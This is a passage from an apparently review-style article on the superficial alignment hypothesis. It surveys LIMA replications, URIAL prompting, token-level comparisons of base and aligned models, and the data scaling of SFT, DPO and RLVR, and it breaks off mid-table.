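In the widest replication, *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models of roughly 7 billion parameters on 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets, using the same procedure throughout. LIMA's data gave no substantial gain over random samples from Alpaca or from UltraChat, a large set of synthetic conversations. On the three models where they compared sizes, 20,000 examples were not consistently better than 1,000. Training worked best on text that the base model could already predict easily, which fits the idea that tuning draws on patterns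 the model has already learned. The evidence is weaker for chat specifically, because only two of the 12 benchmarks test it (MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2) and the main results pool these with mathematics, coding and knowledge tests.

The highest score from a small dataset comes from *Instruct-SkillMix* (2024). The base Llama-3-8B model, trained on 4,000 synthetic examples with no preference training, reached a length-controlled win rate of 42.76% on AlpacaEval 2. Scores rose quickly up to 1,000 examples and had stopped improving by 4,000. Song and colleagues' partly retrained Llama 3 8B Instruct models scored about 30% on the same benchmark.

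### URIAL: three examples and no training

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared base and aligned models token by token and found that most differences were in stylistic tokens. They therefore tried to supply the style through the prompt, without changing the base model's parameters. Their method, URIAL, puts a fixed text of 1,011 tokens before the user's question. The text consists of a system prompt, which describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and three sample questions with answers. One question is about renewable energy, another is about getting a suspect to confess without violating their rights, and the third asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The first two answers open with a greeting and then give a numbered list, while the third is a polite refusal.

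For the evaluation, Lin and colleagues assembled 1,000 prompts, mostly from existing chat benchmarks. GPT-4 graded the answers to 800 of them from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded the other 200 for safety. Unlike most of the LIMA comparisons, these pair each prompted base model with a tuned version of the same model:

| Base model | Base model with URIAL | Official tuned version | Tuning method |
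|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 4.33 | 4.47 | SFT and RLHF |
| Mistral-7b | 4.63 | 4.44 | SFT |
| Llama-2-70b | 4.74 | 4.67 | SFT and RLHF |

Llama-2-7b scored 2.90 without examples and 3.18 with plainly written ones, so most of URIAL's gain came from the restyled answers and the system prompt. Safety accounts for nearly all of the remaining gap between URIAL, which scored 4.29 on it, and the RLHF model, which scored 5.00. On the other five qualities, URIAL averaged 4.34 and the RLHF model 4.36. Expanding the prompt to eight examples raised the safety score to 4.97 but somewhat lowered the other scores.

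On these figures, a page of text in the prompt improved Llama 2's chat performance at least as much as RLHF did. But the grading may be too lenient to reveal a difference. GPT-4, a far stronger model, scored at most 4.80 on the same test, only 0.06 above Llama-2-70b with URIAL. The average also hides the fact that the open models, with or without URIAL, did worse than OpenAI's on mathematics, coding and science. Lin and colleagues advise against replacing SFT or RLHF with URIAL in every case, and say that mathematics, coding and interactive agents may still need training.

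### Where prompting falls short

The most direct reply came from the same group that had tested long answers. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, compared URIAL with official tuned models on MT-Bench. Some of their results:

| Base model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, official | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, official |
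|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beats the official version on the first answer for only two of the models that Zhao and colleagues tried, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had already tested. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the prompted 70B model's score hardly changed, while the official version's score rose by 1.6 points. So the Llama 2 result seems to reflect the weakness of the official model as much as the strength of the prompt.

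The follow-up scores are low partly because URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions. When Zhao and colleagues extended the three examples to two exchanges each, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, closing almost half the gap.

They also found that some of URIAL's success came from its decoding settings rather than its examples. Lin and colleagues had always taken the most probable next token and penalized repetition. With those settings and no examples, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers, compared with 7.00 with URIAL and 8.06 for the official tuned version. Sampling more randomly hurt the base model badly but made little difference to the tuned one. This suggests that the base model's most probable answer is often decent, and that training makes its less probable answers decent too.

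Zhao and colleagues tested what the examples contribute by altering them. Removing the sample questions and keeping only the answers barely changed the score, from 6.99 to 6.94, as would be expected if the examples conveyed only style. But pairing each question with another question's answer lowered the score to 5.04, well below the 6.52 that the model got with no examples in this test. The model evidently picks up more than tone from a prompt, including whether an answer should address the question.

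Adding examples to the prompt helped at first but stopped helping somewhere between 10 and 30 examples. Selecting extra examples for their effect on the MT-Bench score raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on first answers to 7.81, not far below the official 8.27. With the same prompt, however, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was only 8.19%, while the closely related Llama-3-8B reached 42.76% after training on 4,000 examples. Evidence from prompting is therefore a poor substitute for evidence from small-scale training, and vice versa, at least on AlpacaEval 2.

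Zhao and colleagues tested prompting and SFT on Mistral-7B-v0.2 using the same examples. With up to 50 examples, the two methods did about equally well on first answers. With more examples, SFT kept improving up to 4,000 and came close to the official model. SFT also improved follow-up answers, although the training data had no follow-ups. These results fit LIMA's plateau less well, and suggest that "a small number of examples" means a few thousand for some models.

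### Newer base models

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* extends the comparison to SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, two families of open models from 2025. It measures the information needed to adapt a base model to a task, counting the code and any compressed examples or new parameters. On IFEval, an instruction-following test scored by a program, the base models reached their best results with slightly more than 10 million bits (about 1.25 megabytes), far less than the terabytes of pretraining data. But prompting, including URIAL, gave only modest gains, and the best results needed training.

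Even a base model's best result could fall well short of what full post-training achieved. SmolLM3's base model scored 49.6%, compared with 70.5% for the post-trained model. Some of that difference may come from practice on the test's format, since the developers included IFEval training data in post-training.

Newer base models also make the hypothesis harder to test. As *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) points out, nobody can rule out that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on the output of other language models. If they were, they would need little help to write like a chatbot. The style would then come from pretraining, as the hypothesis holds, but only because the pretraining text included some alignment data. Base models also differ a lot from one another. In a few examples examined in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction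 Steering* (2026), Qwen3 base models already gave orderly, informative answers, while Llama-3 base models tended to repeat definitions or echo the prompt. The same small dataset could therefore look sufficient on Qwen3 and inadequate on Llama 3.

### From little data to offline data

The finding that a little data is enough for a good score concerns only one training procedure, so it takes a further assumption to conclude that offline data are as good as online data. The assumption is that the score is already about as high as any training could push that base model on that benchmark, in which case online training would have nothing left to gain.

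For 1,000 SFT examples, this extra premise looks doubtful. The official version of Llama-3-70B beat the prompted base model by 1.25 points on first answers, and models trained on the longest Alpaca answers fell short of preference-trained ones. These results don't show that online training made the difference, because Meta used both PPO and DPO on Llama 3, and a larger fixed dataset or fixed preference pairs might have been enough. LIMA, URIAL and the replies to them are almost entirely about the gap between a small SFT dataset and the best offline training, rather than the gap between the best offline training and online training.

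The origin of the examples matters too. Alpaca's answers came from DaVinci003, which OpenAI had already trained with RLHF, and Lin and colleagues modeled URIAL's examples on the habits of ChatGPT and GPT-4. A model that imitates such answers from a fixed dataset picks up some of the effects of the earlier RLHF, so its score can't show that the RLHF was unnecessary. LIMA is better evidence in this respect, because people wrote nearly all of its answers.

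## Evidence from comparing models token by token

Benchmark scores measure the quality of a model's answers, but not what training changed in the model. Lin and colleagues looked for that change directly by comparing models token by token. The comparison led them to URIAL, and they took its result as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

### How the comparison works

The procedure has four steps:

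1. Give the aligned model a question and let it answer by greedy decoding, which means always taking the most probable next token.
2. At each position, give the base model the question plus everything the aligned model has written so far.
3. Rank the base model's candidates for the next token by probability, and find the rank of the token the aligned model chose.
4. Call the position unshifted if the rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is 4 or worse.

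For Llama-2-7b and its chat version, 77.7% of token positions across 1,000 prompts were unshifted, and 92.2% were unshifted or marginal. In one answer, the word "Chihuahua" and most of the facts about the dog's size were at unshifted positions. The shifted tokens were typically words like "Thank", "However" and "Here", along with words used in apologies and refusals.

Lin and colleagues repeated the count on three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and found that between 5% and 7% of positions were shifted. The 92.2% figure implies 7.8% for Llama-2-7b, slightly above this range. Two of the pairs share the base model Llama-2-7b. Their aligned versions are Llama-2-Chat, which had SFT and then RLHF, and Vicuna-7b-v1.5, which had only SFT. The frequently shifted tokens were also similar in these two pairs. However, the pairs don't isolate the difference between online and offline training, because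 Llama-2-Chat's distance from the base model combines the effects of SFT and RLHF.

The shifts also decreased as the answer went on. The KL divergence between the two models fell, and the base model gave the aligned model's token a steadily higher probability, sometimes close to 1 by the end. Soon after the fifth token, that token's average rank in the base model's predictions was better than 5.

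### The base model didn't write the prefix

In this test, the base model only ranks candidates for the next token of an answer written by the aligned model. By token 50, the previous 49 tokens have settled the format, the approach and perhaps most of the content. Lin and colleagues give an example in which the untuned model fluently completes an answer after the words "Thank you for asking! The". They reasonably conclude that the model already had the knowledge, but they also report that without such an opening, untuned models tend to repeat the question or make up new ones. Agreement late in an answer therefore shows that the base model can continue a good answer, and the early choices may be responsible for much of that agreement.

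The KL divergence between two models' whole answers is exactly the sum of the token-level divergences, averaged over prefixes from the first model (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Sparse but Critical*). Scoring on the aligned model's prefixes is therefore the right way to measure how far training moved the model, but a poor way to predict how the base model would behave on its own.

*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) had a large base model generate the answer, with a small aligned model supplying the next word wherever the base model's top candidate had a probability below 0.3 or 0.4, depending on the model family. The small model usually supplied about 10% of the tokens. On the open-ended prompts that Lin and colleagues had collected, GPT-4o rated the results about as highly as the official aligned models' answers. This partly answers the prefix objection, since a base model could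 write about nine-tenths of a good chat answer if another model started it and occasionally redirected it.

But the same experiment makes it harder to call the inserted words superficial. Most of them were formatting or transition words, such as "Great" or "1.", yet they raised Gemma-2-27b's score on GSM8K from 6.7% to 74.6%. The small model that supplied them scored 63.8% alone, and the official aligned version of the large model scored 85.4%. Some of the gain probably comes from stopping at the final number, which the grading program reads, but that can't explain all of it. On a task that asks for the last letters of several words joined together, where GPT-4o checked the answers, the large model scored 6.7% and the small one 4.7%, but together they reached 86.0%. A phrase like "So, let's" can make a model work through a problem in steps, which can make the answer right, even though a reader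 would see the phrase as a matter of style.

### What fifteen tokens can decide

If 5% of positions are shifted, a 300-token answer contains 15 shifted tokens, but the percentage doesn't show whether they determine the tone or the result.

In an example from *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, a question asks for the total price of three kinds of pastry, and the base and aligned models' top choices differ at 15 positions. Most of the differences concern wording and layout, such as opening with "To" instead of a heading. But at one position the base model's top choice is the digit 8 where the aligned model writes 6, which changes the total from the correct $694 to $894. An answer with only the other 14 changes would read just as well but give the wrong total.

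A model can change a great deal while most of its token choices stay the same. A token that the base model ranks fourth or worse has a probability of at most one quarter under that model. If the aligned model gives such a token a probability near 1, that position adds at least ln 4, or about 1.4 nats, to the KL divergence. Fifteen such positions add about 21 nats, whereas making a one-in-a-thousand trait certain adds only 6.9. Much of the 21 nats may come from trivial preferences, such as "Hello" over "Hi", so the figure doesn't show that alignment is deep.

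Token agreement needs a baseline, because any two competent models will agree on how to finish a common phrase. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of analysis to mathematics and science questions, comparing DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which writes long chains of reasoning, with 1.5-billion-parameter models. For most of the answer, the small base model's top choice differed from the large model's token at only about 20% to 30% of positions. Llama-2-7b and its chat version agree at roughly the same rate, but here the larger model is about twenty times the size of the smaller one and has had extensive training in reasoning. Two models can therefore agree on more than 70% of tokens and still differ greatly in ability.

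Lin and colleagues' finding that disagreement fades didn't hold here either. Disagreement fell to about 20% early on, then climbed back to about 30% and stayed there. A small reasoning model agreed closely with the large one throughout, so the difference in size probably isn't the main cause of the disagreement. The disagreements clustered at the starts of sentences, in words like "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". Li and colleagues describe these words as stylistic, but conclude that reasoning is less superficial than instruction-following because the disagreement persists. However, "wait" often introduces a check of the previous step, so its role is more than stylistic.

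*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* tried to separate style from substance by limiting what a model could change. It froze the base Llama 2 models except for the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities, and trained that layer to imitate the chat models. This training could change which words the models favored but not how they processed the question. On average, it recovered 58% of the chat models' gain on GSM8K and 78% on TruthfulQA. The 7-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score rose from 3.7% to 14.0%, compared with 23.0% for the chat version.

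The new layer reproduced the chat model's probabilities almost perfectly over roughly the first ten tokens, where the two original models differed most. Later differences were smaller but harder to remove. So the shifts do fade over the course of an answer, as Lin and colleagues found, but those that remain are less superficial by this definition. (The definition is debatable, since the final layer sees a summary of the entire context and can do more than swap synonyms.)

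### Online training on mathematics also changes few tokens

Meng and colleagues, part of the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, found that reinforcement learning on hard mathematics produces sparser shifts, whereas it should produce denser ones if sparsity were a sign of superficial training. They compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after RLVR with two recipes. SimpleRL uses GRPO with fairly tight constraints, while DAPO is a GRPO variant that drops the KL penalty and lets a token's probability rise further before clipping stops it. The test problems came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

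They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' next-token distributions instead of ranks. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and log 2, about 0.69, when they don't overlap. On AIME 2024, the divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. Even where the divergence was substantial, the trained model's top choice was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time under DAPO and over 90% under SimpleRL. Most of those positions would be unshifted or marginal under URIAL's classification.

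These measurements have the same weakness as URIAL's, because the trained model wrote the prefixes. But Meng and colleagues followed them with an experiment that Lin and colleagues didn't have, which they call cross-sampling. In the forward version, the base model writes the solution, and at positions where the divergence exceeds a threshold, the next token comes from the trained model instead. The reverse version starts with the trained model and inserts tokens from the base model. They then measured how many substitutions it took to recover the accuracy gained in training, or to erase it:

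| Test and recipe | Direction | Tokens changed per answer | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | forward | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | reverse | 29 | 5% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | forward | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | reverse | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | forward | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | over 14% |
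| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | reverse | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | forward | 230 | 6.5% | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | reverse | 181 | 9.9% | 32% | under 4.5% |

The counts exclude substitutions where both models produced the same token. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of substitutions grew, so no single token was decisive. The choice of positions still mattered. When Meng and colleagues inserted DAPO tokens at random positions, accuracy on AIME 2024 improved only slowly.

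Changing under a tenth of the tokens was therefore enough to raise accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to over 44%. This large gain in capability came from online training. Many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a human, yet replacing them made the solution go wrong. That casts doubt on sorting tokens into style and substance by looking at them, which is how Lin and colleagues reached their conclusion about chat.

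Making only a few substitutions can still require a lot of skill. In forward cross-sampling, the trained model conditions on all the preceding text, and its probabilities determine both where to intervene and what to insert. Similarly, a grandmaster might win a club player's game by overruling only two moves out of forty, but would need a much deeper understanding of chess to choose those moves.

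These results still give the superficial alignment hypothesis some support. RLVR mostly promoted tokens that were already plausible under the base model. Under DAPO, only about 5% of the trained model's top choices at high-divergence positions had a base probability below 1%, and under SimpleRL almost none did. The individual steps were thus largely available after pretraining, and RLVR made the model produce them more reliably. But if that change counts as superficial, the hypothesis applies to mathematics as well as chat, so it can't explain why offline training would suffice for chat but not for mathematics.

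### Who wrote the training text

Meng and colleagues also ran SFT on the same base model, using 42,000 examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The shifts were larger and more numerous than under DAPO, and occurred throughout the answer. SFT also promoted more tokens from outside the base model's top three. Offline training can therefore make denser changes than online training.

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, found a similar contrast with URIAL's own method. They turned programming problems into reasoning exercises in ordinary language, then trained models on them with either SFT or GRPO. Their results can be set beside those of Lin and colleagues:

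| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT and RLHF for chat (Lin and colleagues) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| SFT on reasoning (Zhang and colleagues) | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO on reasoning (Zhang and colleagues) | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

SFT on reasoning problems shifted about as many tokens as Llama 2's entire chat training. GRPO shifted about one token in 500, but it raised the average mathematics score more than SFT did on all three models tested. On Qwen3-4B, the score rose 4.8 points with GRPO and 0.8 with SFT. The share of shifted tokens therefore doesn't measure how much a model has learned.

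Zhang and colleagues argue that SFT taught the models the phrasing of the training data, because the shifted words included "requested", "allowed" and "algorithm". The words shifted by GRPO included "count", "sum" and "determined", which they take as a sign of more targeted changes to computation. These words are suggestive evidence at best, since words like "sum" are common in such exercises. The starting models also weren't base models in the usual sense. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B had already learned to reason from another model's answers, and the two Qwen3 models appear to have had post-training as well. The GRPO figure may be low partly because there was little left to change.

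A simpler explanation for both contrasts is that the training text had different authors. In GRPO and DAPO, the model trains on its own answers, which consist mostly of tokens to which it already assigns high probability. The SFT runs trained on text that another model had written, so they had to raise the probability of many unlikely tokens, important or not. *Sparse but Critical* and *The Imitation Game* both changed the training method and the author together, so neither can rule this out. If authorship explains the contrasts, offline DPO should also make sparse changes when the starting model wrote both answers in each pair, and denser changes when other models wrote them.

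### Why sparsity doesn't explain parity on chat

Chat training changes a model's predictions at only a few token positions, but that can't explain why offline training is enough for chat. Online training on mathematics also changes predictions at few positions, and those changes account for large gains in accuracy. An explanation has to rest on some property that the changes have in chat but not in reasoning.

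Offline training may match online RLHF on chat benchmarks because the tokens that chat training changes most come early in the answer. The first token depends only on the prompt, so a fixed dataset contains the same context the model will have in use. Later tokens also depend on what the model has already written, which drifts away from the text in the dataset as training changes the model. This drift should do little harm if chat training mostly affects the opening and the rest follows from it. In mathematics, Meng and colleagues found that the average shift was also largest at the beginning, but individual solutions had large shifts scattered throughout. Fresh samples from the model would be more useful there, since they include the situations that its own earlier steps create. This explanation is inferred from the token data, and none of these experiments tests it.

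A direct test would compare the two kinds of training with each other. Lin and colleagues measured the whole distance from base model to chat assistant, whereas offline parity mostly concerns the last stretch, after SFT. There appears to be no published study that compares offline DPO with online training token by token on chat. The closest recent work, *Se-DPO* (2026), follows DPO alone. It uses the fact that DPO's implicit reward for an answer is a sum over its tokens:

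$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The tokens with the largest terms early in training had only limited overlap with those at the end, so even for a single method, which tokens have the largest terms depends on when in training they are measured.

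The missing experiment would train two copies of one SFT model on the same prompts, one with offline DPO and the other with online DPO, and score both models on prefixes from each. Cross-sampling could then identify which tokens account for any difference in win rate. If swapping only greetings, headings and list markers removed the difference, that would be much better evidence that it is stylistic than a count of shifted positions.

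## What further training adds on mathematics, code and multi-step questions

Zhou and colleagues tested LIMA on open-ended prompts, while Raghavendra and colleagues ran the same kind of small-data experiment on tasks with right answers. They ran SFT on base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, one task at a time, with growing sets of examples, and measured accuracy at each size.

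The tasks were grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), coding, instruction following (IFEval) and multi-hop questions. Answering a multi-hop question requires two facts in sequence. One example asks which government position was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*, so the model must first identify her as Shirley Temple.

### Accuracy keeps rising after the model has learned the format

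If training taught only a format, accuracy should jump with the first few examples and then level off. In fact it kept rising, roughly following a power law

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

where $P$ is accuracy in percent and $D$ is the number of examples. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, $a$ is 19.47 and $b$ is 7.66. The fitted accuracy is therefore about 35% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after the full 7,500. Multiplying the data by ten multiplies accuracy by $10^{1/b}$, which gives these relative gains for the smallest model in each family:

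| Task and training set | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 35% | 59% | 52% |
| Multi-hop questions (SubQA) | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Coding (StarCoder Self-Align) | 10% | 14% | 38% |
| Instruction following (Conifer) | 21% | 28% | 26% |
| Instruction following (Dolly) | 12% | 16% | 17% |

These curves rise slowly. Doubling Llama-3-8B's GSM8K score would take about 200 times as much data, and the formula would reach 100% at around 280,000 examples, so the real curve has to flatten before then. The table also doesn't divide neatly into skills that keep improving and styles that saturate, since coding on Llama-3-8B improves more slowly than instruction following with either training set. The choice of training data matters too, because Conifer's prompts resemble the IFEval test much more closely than Dolly's do.

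Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o check the wrong answers of Llama 3 models for bad formatting, faulty reasoning and, in mathematics, arithmetic slips. Format errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew to its full size. This is their best evidence that training changes more than style. They also report that reasoning errors track the total number of mistakes almost perfectly, with an $r^2$ of 0.98 in mathematics, but this is weak evidence because it comes from four versions of a model, and a wrong answer in the right format almost has to contain an error of reasoning or arithmetic.

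Some of the results favor the hypothesis. Within each task the curves for different models didn't cross, so the better base model stayed ahead at every dataset size. And Raghavendra and colleagues themselves leave open whether the models improved their reasoning or learned to apply it more effectively. (Memorized test questions probably don't explain the trend, because it looked similar on GSM1k, a newer set of comparable problems.)

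### The judge preferred the less accurate model

In one experiment, Raghavendra and colleagues trained two copies of Llama-3-8B, one on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 examples of the task itself. They measured both models' accuracy on the task, then used GPT-4o with the LIMA study's judging prompt to pick the preferred answers.

| Test | Accuracy, LIMA data | Accuracy, task data | Judge prefers LIMA model | Judge prefers task model | Neither |
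|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% | 14.2% |
| SubQA | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% | 23% |

On GSM8K, the task-trained model was right about three times as often as the LIMA model, yet the judge preferred its answer on only about three of the 1,319 problems. The task-trained model must have been right and the LIMA model wrong on at least 31.8% of the problems. The judge chose the LIMA model's answer on all but at most 15.6%. If the judge saw the same answers that were scored for accuracy, it chose a wrong answer over a right one on at least 16% of the problems, or more than 200.

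The judge preferred the more accurate model on SubQA, so it doesn't always ignore correctness. Formatting may explain why the result differed from GSM8K. The GSM8K training answers are terse sub-questions and calculations separated by asterisks, with the final number after four hash marks. The SubQA answers start by proposing to go step by step and end with a sentence giving the final answer, which is closer to how an assistant writes. SubQA's test set has only 100 questions, so its results are less precise.

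Both models had offline training, so this isn't a comparison of offline with online methods. But if a judge can prefer a model that is 32 points less accurate, it could also rate two models as tied when they differ in ability.

### Using facts from after pretraining

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested the claim that knowledge comes from pretraining. They wrote a direct question and a two-step question about each of 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's pretraining data end. For example, one direct question was who had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and the two-step question was who that artist's father is.

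When the prompt supplied the relevant event, the base model answered 34% of the two-step questions correctly. A version tuned on LIMA's data answered 48% correctly, and a version trained on multi-hop questions answered 71%, even though its training data didn't mention the new events. Learning to answer like an assistant accounts for less than half of the improvement from 34% to 71%. The rest came from practice at combining facts, or at least at writing out the steps that combine them.

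After SFT on the events, the base model answered 65% of the direct questions, up from 8%, but still only 37% of the two-step ones. Fine-tuning can therefore add knowledge, which contradicts the strictest reading of the hypothesis. But Zhou and colleagues wrote that knowledge is learned "almost entirely" in pretraining, and a hundred facts are a tiny addition to what a model learns there.

### Demonstrations first, preferences second

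All of those models had only SFT. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) added offline preference training, mainly DPO, and studied how to split a fixed number of examples between SFT and preference training. They did more than 1,000 training runs, with up to 20,000 examples each, on summarization, helpfulness, instruction following and grade-school mathematics.

With fewer than 1,000 training examples, using all of them for SFT worked best. With more examples, it was better to use a larger share for preference training. On three of the four tasks, including mathematics, training on 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT worked about as well as training on 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT.

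Skipping SFT worked badly, especially in mathematics, where applying DPO directly to a base model brought only modest gains. Moving less than 10% of the budget to SFT raised the GSM8K results by 15% to 20%. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter read 50 answers by hand to find out why. The base model often answered with only a word or phrase, even when the instructions asked for steps. DPO on 10,000 pairs produced some steps but didn't teach the requested format. They suggest that DPO penalizes the model for moving so far from its usual behavior. Lowering $\beta$, which weakens the penalty, helped slightly.

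Style matters in mathematics as well, since a model that doesn't write out its working gets fewer problems right. A small set of demonstrations teaches it to do so, much as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict. After that, preference data added little, and even the best split was only modestly better on mathematics than SFT alone. The study had no online runs, so we can't tell from it whether fresh samples would have added more.

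### What retraining the output layer can recover

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, by Chen, Perin and colleagues, defines superficial knowledge as whatever a base model can acquire when only its output layer, a single matrix, is trained to imitate the aligned model.

By this definition, safety training on Llama 2 was superficial, but mathematics training was only partly superficial. The retrained layer recovered 53% of the GSM8K gain on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 62% on the 13-billion-parameter version. It recovered less on Mistral-7B-v0.3 (25%) and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model (38%).

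In one problem, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the model has to find his weekly total. The base model answers 180 meters. With the retrained layer, it clearly explains how to multiply sprints by distance but still answers 180, because it overlooks that he runs them three times a week. The chat model gives the correct answer, 540 meters.

Chen and colleagues also tuned each base model on LIMA's data. The GSM8K score rose slightly on Llama 2 but fell from 63.8% to 49.1% on Qwen and from 22.4% to 1.4% on Mistral. The grader takes the last number in the answer, which probably explains part of such a steep drop. Still, training on data that are good enough for chat can lower a model's mathematics scores.

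### Measuring adaptation in bits

These studies disagree partly because they use different standards. For Raghavendra and colleagues, training is superficial if performance stops improving after a few examples, and for Chen and colleagues it is superficial if the last layer can absorb it. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose a common measure. The complexity of a task is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. If the program may use a model with parameters $\theta$, this becomes

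$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

where $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the target score and $P_\theta$ the program with access to the model. The hypothesis then claims that many tasks that would otherwise need very long programs need only short ones once a pretrained model is available.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues build many programs and record how long each is and how well it does. Each program is a Python script plus one of three kinds of content:

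| Method | What the program stores | How its size is counted |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples | the examples, compressed by the model | the model's surprise at the text, in bits |
| Adding an adapter | a small set of extra parameters | usually 16 bits per parameter |
| Prompting | the prompt, compressed by the model | the model's surprise at the text, in bits |

The compression matters a great deal because text takes many bits to encode only if the model gives it a low probability. A token with a probability of 0.9 takes only 0.15 bits, whereas one with a probability of 0.001 takes about 10. A worked solution of 100 highly predictable tokens might therefore fit into 15 bits.

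With a program of 4,358 bits, the base model Olmo3-32B solved 72.2% of GSM8K. Without help, none of the three base models in the study exceeded 29.6%. The prompting script alone takes up 3,704 bits. If the program used prompting, as most of the shortest ones did, its examples took up only the remaining 654 bits, or about 82 bytes. That seems too little to teach arithmetic, so most of the ability must have been in the model already.

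Higher scores require longer programs, although Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% with 151 kilobytes and much longer programs brought no substantial improvement. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this link between score and program length to answer Raghavendra and colleagues. They argue that slow improvement with more data doesn't refute the hypothesis, because a high enough target may require any amount of information. They reply to Chen and colleagues that retraining the output layer gives programs that are neither short nor accurate, and that they see no reason to restrict "superficial" to what a linear layer can express. The output layer of Llama-2-7B, for example, has about 131 million parameters, which take up 2.1 billion bits at 16 bits each.

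By their measure, instruction following is less shallow than mathematics. Olmo3-7B needed about 25 million bits to reach its best IFEval score, 68.5%, and about 5 million to reach its best GSM8K score, 67.6%. If style took fewer bits than reasoning, IFEval should have needed fewer than GSM8K. But IFEval isn't a chat benchmark. It checks rules such as writing only in lowercase, and a model can be pleasant to talk to without following them reliably.

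These numbers are upper bounds on program length, since a shorter program may exist that nobody has found, so they don't prove that instruction following is the deeper task. Some of the bounds look very loose. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, reached its best GSM8K score only at 50 billion bits, roughly the size of the whole model at 16 bits per parameter. But the mathematics dataset used to train it compresses to about 30 million bits. A program that stored the data and repeated the training should do about as well at less than a thousandth of the length.

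Vergara-Browne and colleagues also don't set a threshold below which a task counts as superficial, because they see no principled way to choose one. They therefore can't say whether the hypothesis holds for a given task.

The definition of superficiality counts a program's length but not its running time. A program could store a few hundred compressed problems with their answers, run reinforcement learning on them for weeks, and still count as short. A task can therefore be superficial in this sense and still need online training.

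### Whether RLVR adds abilities

Researchers have similarly disputed whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) teaches models to solve new problems or makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 counts a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts is correct.

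Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after RLVR. The trained models won when $k$ was small, but the base models caught up as $k$ grew and usually overtook them. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of competition mathematics:

| Model | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
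|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
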